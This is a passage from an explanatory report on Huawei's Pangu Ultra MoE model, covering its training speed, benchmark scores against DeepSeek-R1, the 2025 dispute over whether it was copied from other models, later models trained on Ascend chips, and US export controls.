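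Zhao gives no tokens per second for the new MFU figure, so it is harder to check than the old one. If speed rose in proportion to MFU, each chip processed about 325 tokens a second and the cluster about 3.2 million, roughly what DeepSeek got from 2,048 H800s. But longer texts would also have raised MFU, by adding attention work, without making the cluster process tokens any faster. One change Zhao lists is rearranging the training data to even out attention work between copies of the model, so text length clearly mattered.

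At 1.46 million tokens a second, training would have taken about 143 days without interruptions, if the "18TB" of data in Zhao's article means 18 trillion tokens. A run of that length ending on 7 May, when Huawei published test scores for the finished model, would have started in mid-December 2024, slightly before DeepSeek published V3's design. Since early training probably ran at lower speeds, 143 days is a minimum for a cluster of that size. Huawei may have used more chips for part of the run, or continued training after 7 May.

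### Scores against DeepSeek-R1

*Pangu Ultra MoE* compares the model with R1 on 14 tests. The new model is ahead on nine, level on two and behind on three, mostly by small margins. These are eight of them:

| Test | Subject | Pangu Ultra MoE | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | competition mathematics | 81.3 | 79.8 |
| AIME 2025 | competition mathematics | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | graduate-level science | 75.3 | 71.5 |
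| LiveCodeBench | programming | 64.3 | 65.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | general knowledge | 83.5 | 84.0 |
| C-SimpleQA | short factual questions in Chinese | 70.3 | 63.7 |
| MedQA | medical exam questions | 87.1 | 85.8 |
| MedMCQA | medical exam questions | 80.8 | 78.6 |

Most of these gaps are too small to show a real difference between the models. The 1.5-point gap on AIME 2024 is less than half a question. The exam has only 30 questions, so at a score near 80%, chance variation in which problems are included gives a standard error of about 7 points. The 3.8-point lead on GPQA-Diamond amounts to seven or eight of its 198 questions, which could also be due to chance. The 6.6-point lead on C-SimpleQA is harder to attribute to chance. Overall, the table supports Huawei's description of the two models as comparable, but it doesn't establish which is better.

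The scores also come from different test conditions. The Pangu Team marks results from its own testing with an asterisk. In the main table, R1 has only one such score, 81.2 on the programming test MBPP+, where the models tied. R1's other scores there evidently come from published results. The team must have run Pangu Ultra MoE itself, but it doesn't say how many attempts it averaged per question or how long it let the model reason. Either factor can shift an AIME score by more than 1.5 points.

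Pangu Ultra MoE scores only about a point higher on AIME 2024 and GPQA-Diamond than the dense Pangu Ultra from a month earlier. However, it needs less computation because it uses less than a third as many parameters per token.

Of the four models Huawei chose for comparison, only R1 was trained for long reasoning. The others were DeepSeek's V3-0324, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Plus and MiniMax-Text-01, from the Chinese company MiniMax. The table left out Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, released in April. Huawei limited the table to MoE models, which could explain these omissions, because Google and OpenAI don't publish their models' designs. The table also left out Alibaba's Qwen3, whose largest version is an MoE model with public weights, but Alibaba had released it only about a week before Huawei's report. Jiang, Lu and colleagues later tested the four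 omitted models on olympiad problems in *Evaluation of Olympiad Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Chinese Contexts*, and all four did well. Gemini 2.5 Pro came second with 44 points, o3 third with 39, o4-mini joint fifth with 32, and Qwen3 joint seventh with 28. Matching R1 in May 2025 therefore put Huawei level with the best open model of January, but some way behind the leaders.

*Pangu Ultra MoE* contains very little about the training data. The team says it controlled quality strictly and aimed for diverse and complex texts, but it doesn't name the sources, give the mix of languages, or report any check for test questions in the data. These omissions matter most for AIME, because the questions and answers go online soon after each exam. R1 came out in January 2025, before the 2025 exam, so it can't have trained on those questions. Huawei finished its model after the exam and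 would have to show its data to rule this out. The team also doesn't say who or what wrote the reasoning examples used in post-training. If some came from R1, which anyone could download, reaching R1's level would have been considerably easier.

### Outside tests and later models

At first, nobody outside Huawei could test the model because the company had not published its weights. The one independent result cited in Zhao's article is for a different Huawei model, the 72-billion-parameter Pangu Pro MoE, so it is not evidence about the 718-billion-parameter model. Pangu Pro MoE tied for first place among Chinese models with fewer than 100 billion parameters in SuperCLUE, a Chinese ranking. Ben Jiang writes in *Alibaba's AI model outperforms Chinese rivals, ranks just behind OpenAI, Anthropic* that SuperCLUE's tests include calculation, logical reasoning, coding and reading comprehension.

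Huawei released the weights for V1.1 of the large model in October 2025. According to the description on GitCode's *openharmony-models* page, this version is better at using software tools and makes up fewer facts than V1.0, so its scores can't confirm those in the May table. Huawei's release notice, *openPangu-Ultra-MoE-718B-V1.1今日正式开源,部署指南来啦!* (2025), gives no scores, and its instructions require at least 32 Ascend chips with 64 gigabytes of memory each, more than most independent testers have.

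Much smaller models have since beaten Pangu Ultra MoE's May 2025 scores. Huawei's openPangu-R-72B-2512, which has a tenth of the parameters, scores 81.3 on AIME 2025 and 83.2 on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 70.0 and 75.3 for Pangu Ultra MoE. Ascend-SACT's *Qwen3.5-27B 精度评测报告* (April 2026) reports that an Alibaba model with 27 billion parameters scored 84.3% on GPQA-Diamond, running on four Ascend chips.

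## The origin dispute, later Ascend models and export controls, July 2025 to December 2026

On 30 June 2025 Huawei published the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, its 72-billion-parameter model. Within a week it denied copying the model from Alibaba. An accusation about DeepSeek and the 718-billion-parameter model followed almost immediately.

### The charge against Pangu Pro MoE

A group calling itself HonestAGI made the first accusation on 4 July. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) argued in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* that Huawei had "upcycled" Alibaba's dense model Qwen2.5-14B, meaning that it had copied the finished model's parameters into a larger MoE model and trained that further.

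Their test compares the attention parts of two models. Each layer has four attention matrices, and the group calculated the standard deviation of the numbers in each one. Plotting these values from the first layer to the last gives four curves per model. The group rescaled the curves to the same average and spread, then measured how closely the two models' curves matched, with 1 meaning an identical shape. Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B scored between 0.867 and 0.973 on the four matrices, with an average of 0.927. Most pairs of models scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

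The result is striking but is not proof. Within the Qwen family, whose models share infrastructure and training methods, correlations ran from 0.4 to 0.9, so similar methods may sometimes produce fairly similar curves without copying. zhangxinyue (2025), writing for the Chinese news site TMTPost, reported that some commenters thought standard deviations were not enough to show that two models are related. That objection now looks weaker because Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, report that HonestAGI's method reached 99.6% accuracy on a public benchmark of related and unrelated models. They still list Pangu Pro MoE among models "of unclear origin".

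Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, the research division behind the model, denied the charge on 5 July. According to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, the lab said it had not built the model by further training another company's model. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* quotes the lab as acknowledging that some basic components drew on open-source code. Reusing code under an open license is normal and would not explain a resemblance between trained weights.

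### The letter about the 718-billion-parameter model

On 6 July an anonymous letter, *盘古之殇* (2025), appeared on GitHub. Its author claimed to work on the Pangu team and wrote that Huawei had imitated the size of DeepSeek's model after V3 and R1 came out. According to the author, two groups then each worked on a 718-billion-parameter model. One allegedly loaded DeepSeek-V3's weights, froze them and continued training, without renaming the folder that held them. The other trained its model from scratch on Ascend and ran into many problems.

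The letter is unverified. Its author admits that some of it comes from colleagues, and provides no internal records, citing a fear of being traced. The author also does not say which of the two models Huawei described in *Pangu Ultra MoE*.

However, the letter supports Huawei's main claim about its chips. In a later addition, the author writes that colleagues trained the 135-billion-parameter dense model and one of the 718-billion-parameter models from scratch on a very large Ascend cluster. Someone who only wanted to damage Huawei would have had no reason to add this. If the whole letter is true, Ascend chips can train a model of this size, but the scores published in May may come from the model that started from DeepSeek's weights.

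Huawei's denial doesn't help here, because it came a day before the letter and concerned only Pangu Pro MoE.

The published design gives only a little evidence about the model's origin. DeepSeek-V3 represents each token with 7,168 numbers and Pangu Ultra MoE with 7,680, which rules out only the simplest kind of copying, loading V3's matrices unchanged. An engineer could still have added rows or columns to each matrix, frozen the old numbers and trained the new ones, which would fit the letter's description of frozen parameters. Huawei says it used TinyInit, a method for choosing small random starting values, which makes sense only for a model trained from scratch. But that evidence comes from Huawei itself.

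The schedule is a little awkward for Huawei because, if the run took the estimated 143 days, it began slightly before DeepSeek published V3, and Huawei had already chosen nearly the same model shape. But the estimate is too uncertain to be strong evidence, since Huawei may have used more chips for part of the run or trained on fewer than 18 trillion tokens.

Comparing the weights directly would be much better evidence. This has been possible since 15 October 2025, when Huawei released version 1.1 of the 718-billion-parameter model. It doesn't require running the model, which few outsiders have the chips to do.

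Zhang and Goldstein's method shows how this could work. It starts with the two models' embedding tables, which hold the list of numbers for each token, and uses only the tokens that both models share. The method looks for the reordering of one table's columns that best lines up with the other's and gives the match a score, c. If the models started from independent random values, the probability p of a score that high by chance is roughly bounded by

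ln p ≤ ln(n!) − c²/2

where n is the number of columns and n! allows for all the possible reorderings. Further training does little to hide a match. Reordering or rotating all of a model's internal dimensions together leaves its answers unchanged, so the corrections made in training hardly push the model in those directions.

To test this, Zhang and Goldstein took a small Qwen model with 896 columns, replaced its embedding table with a blank one for a different tokenizer, and trained it on another 12 billion tokens. The score still reached 325.9, which puts the probability of a chance match at about 1 in 10²⁰⁸⁰⁶. Models trained on the same data from different random starts showed no significant match.

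The method can compare models with different widths and tokenizers, so it should work on Huawei's model and V3. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison in English. A match would be strong evidence for the letter's allegation. Finding no match would count against the allegation but leave some doubt, because the method can miss deliberate disguises and version 1.1 may not descend from the model Huawei tested in May.

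### Later training on Ascend

Since the dispute, Huawei and others have reported several more large training projects on Ascend:

| Model | Reported | Total parameters | Active parameters | Ascend chips | Work done on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeleChat3-MoE, largest version | December 2025 | 1,119 billion | not listed | 8,192 | all training |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | June 2026 | 1.6 trillion | not listed | at least 1,000 | post-training only |
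| openPangu-2.0-Pro | July 2026 | 505 billion | 18 billion | not listed | all pre-training |
| Xing4.1-Preview | November 2026 | 285 billion | 17 billion | 8,192 | all pre-training |

TeleChat3-MoE and Xing4.1-Preview are the most useful evidence because they come from the state-owned operator China Telecom. China Telecom had trained an early TeleChat model on 640 Nvidia A100 chips. It then moved to a cluster of up to 8,000 Ascend chips, according to *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025). *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes three more models, with 105, 438 and 1,119 billion parameters. Many of the report's authors work at Huawei, so the supplier heavily supported its customer's project.

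Much of that report is about checking that Ascend chips calculate correctly. For single operations, the team compared the chips' results with higher-precision results from an ordinary processor. For whole models, they ran the same training on two kinds of hardware, starting with a tiny model on one chip and increasing the model size and number of chips until the results differed. In one project with thousands of chips, the first predictions matched but the corrections to the parameters didn't. The team traced the error to one software framework, which applied weight decay differently. Weight decay shrinks parameters slightly during training. Without this check, the team might have blamed the model's design or the chips.

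Xing4.1-Preview is smaller than the largest TeleChat3 model, but its designers adapted it more closely to Huawei's hardware. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), a report by China Telecom's Xingchen AGI Lab, describes the Ascend 910C as strong at matrix arithmetic but weaker in simpler operations and memory bandwidth. Huawei's designers had faced a similar imbalance with the 910B, and the lab chose a similar solution, with fewer, wider layers. It compared a 60-layer model with a 45-layer one that had wider experts and used eight of them per token instead of six. The 45-layer model trained about 10% faster.

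The lab also removed the pipeline stages, which had left Huawei's chips idle about a tenth of the time, and this raised training throughput by 16.1%. It spread the model's stored state across chips according to the speed of the links between them. Delays in the host processors were still a problem, as they had been for Huawei. Reserving some processor cores for training and moving other tasks off them raised throughput by 1% to 2% on 512 chips and by 5% to 10% on 8,192.

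量子位's *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026) reports that Xing4.1-Preview came third in two SuperCLUE rankings of November 2026. It scored 96.2 on agent tasks, 0.4 points behind the leaders, and 73.3 on coding. These are outside tests, which Pangu Ultra MoE lacked in May 2025, but each ranking covered only six models, according to Radar Digital's *China Telecom trains 285B AI with Huawei chips* (2026). The two leaders on agent tasks, from DeepSeek and the Chinese company Zhipu, were "Flash" versions, a label developers usually give their lighter models.

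Huawei's next large model was openPangu-2.0-Pro. 智东西's *5050亿参数！余承东开源盘古新模型，“世界第一”还有些距离* (2026) describes pre-training on about 34 trillion tokens: 25 trillion of general text, 8 trillion chosen to teach reasoning, and 1.4 trillion in a final stage with long documents and records of agents performing tasks. Huawei published no comparison with competitors' models and acknowledged that its model was clearly behind the best ones on complex software tasks.

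Sources differ on which chips Huawei used for training. Open Source For You's *huawei open sources 505b openpangu ai drops weights and code* (2026) names the Ascend 910B, whereas 智东西 describes tuning the training for CloudMatrix 384, which uses the 910C. Open Source For You also suggests this could be the first open model above 500 billion parameters pre-trained without Nvidia chips. Huawei released its 718-billion-parameter model nine months earlier, so this could be true only if that model doesn't count, for example because it began with DeepSeek's weights.

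Huawei has become more open since the dispute. In September 2026 it released the code for every main stage of training, according to TechNode's *Huawei open-sources openPangu-2.0 pretraining, SFT and RL code* (2026). Outsiders with enough Ascend chips can now test the training speed, which they could not do in May 2025.

*Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reports that Huawei and three Shenzhen research institutions post-trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, updating all of its 1.6 trillion parameters. This work tested memory and communication at a larger scale than Pangu Ultra MoE did. But post-training is far shorter than pre-training, so it shows less about whether the chips can run reliably for months.

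### US rules since May 2025

On 13 May 2025, six days after Huawei published *Pangu Ultra MoE*, the US Bureau of Industry and Security warned that using Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D chips without a license risked violating US export rules. The bureau presumed that Huawei had designed the chips with American software or had them made on American equipment. The warning applied worldwide but probably mattered most to companies outside China with American customers or suppliers, which had more to lose than a Chinese state-owned company that already had trouble buying Nvidia chips.

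The US has changed its policy on Nvidia's sales to China more than once. In April 2025 the government began requiring a license for the H20, a slower chip Nvidia had designed for China. In July it said it would grant such licenses. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the much faster H200, and in January 2026 the Bureau replaced its presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review.

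Chinese companies can also rent Nvidia chips in other countries. According to Radar Digital, the United States published rules on 19 November 2026 to limit such remote access for certain Chinese companies. China Telecom released Xing4.1-Preview four days later. 智东西's *国芯训国模，真交卷了* (2026) presented the model as a response to the tighter restrictions and argued that domestic chips had gone from a backup plan to a necessity.

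### Do the controls speed up substitution or hold it back?

Critics of the controls argue that they create customers for Huawei. China Telecom's move from Nvidia to Ascend fits that argument, though a state-owned company might have switched anyway. Huawei has also worked on the weaknesses that showed up in 2025. In the speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), Huawei executive Eric Xu promised a new generation of chips every year, open-source software, and Huawei's own high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip's processor. The new Ascend 950 chips also support 8-bit floating-point numbers. The Ascend 910B lacked that format, which was one reason it trained so much more slowly than DeepSeek's Nvidia H800s.

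Defenders of the controls reply that training a model on Ascend does not show that Huawei can make enough good chips. Xu's own statements support them. He expects mainland China to lag in chip manufacturing "for a relatively long time". The Ascend 950 is to perform 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, about half as many as the H800 that DeepSeek used in 2024. Huawei does not expect to match the H800 on this measure until the Ascend 960, due at the end of 2027. It plans to make up for slower chips by linking more of them, up to 15,488 in the largest system that Xu announced, but that makes the number of chips it can produce even more important.

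Estimates of that number are rough. Jeffrey Kessler, who headed the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. In September Xu said Huawei had deployed more than 300 systems with up to 384 Ascend 910C chips each. Three hundred full systems would hold about 115,000 chips. By Huawei's figures, their combined peak speed would equal that of about 91,000 H800s (the conversion assumes 16-bit arithmetic and is not Huawei's). That is enough for many training runs the size of Pangu Ultra MoE's, but Huawei had spread the systems over more than 20 customers, who also needed them to run finished models.

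Xu's schedule put the release of the faster Ascend 950DT, the version suited to training, in the fourth quarter of 2026, so customers had to train on older Ascend chips for most of that year. China Telecom used the 910C for Xing4.1-Preview.

Huawei's published models show no move to much larger training runs, which also suggests a shortage of chips. Pre-training openPangu-2.0-Pro took about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, estimated at six operations per active parameter per token. By the same estimate, DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴, more than a year and a half earlier. The cluster that trained Pangu Ultra MoE could have done the newer run in about four months at its reported speed (these calculations are not Huawei's either). There are other possible reasons besides a chip shortage. Huawei may have kept the active parameters low to make the model cheap to run, and it may have trained larger models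 that it hasn't published.

Most leading Chinese developers also seem to have kept using Nvidia chips for pre-training. *TeleChat to Xing4* notes that most open models are trained on GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia makes. 智东西 wrote in November 2026 that very few Chinese models above 100 billion parameters had used domestic chips and software throughout.

DeepSeek is the most important case. eHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break from Nvidia* (2026) reports that DeepSeek tested V4's method for spreading experts across chips on both Nvidia and Ascend hardware. Huawei said that its chips had done part of the training of V4-Flash, the lighter version, according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*. Huawei would have had good reason to announce it if Ascend chips had also pre-trained the larger V4-Pro, so Nvidia chips probably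 did most of that pre-training.

Alibaba may be moving away from Nvidia without turning to Huawei. The Chinese business outlet 第一财经 reported in a headline on 19 November 2026 that Alibaba was already training its next Qwen model on chips from its subsidiary T-Head. T-Head still needs a foundry to make its chips, as Huawei does.
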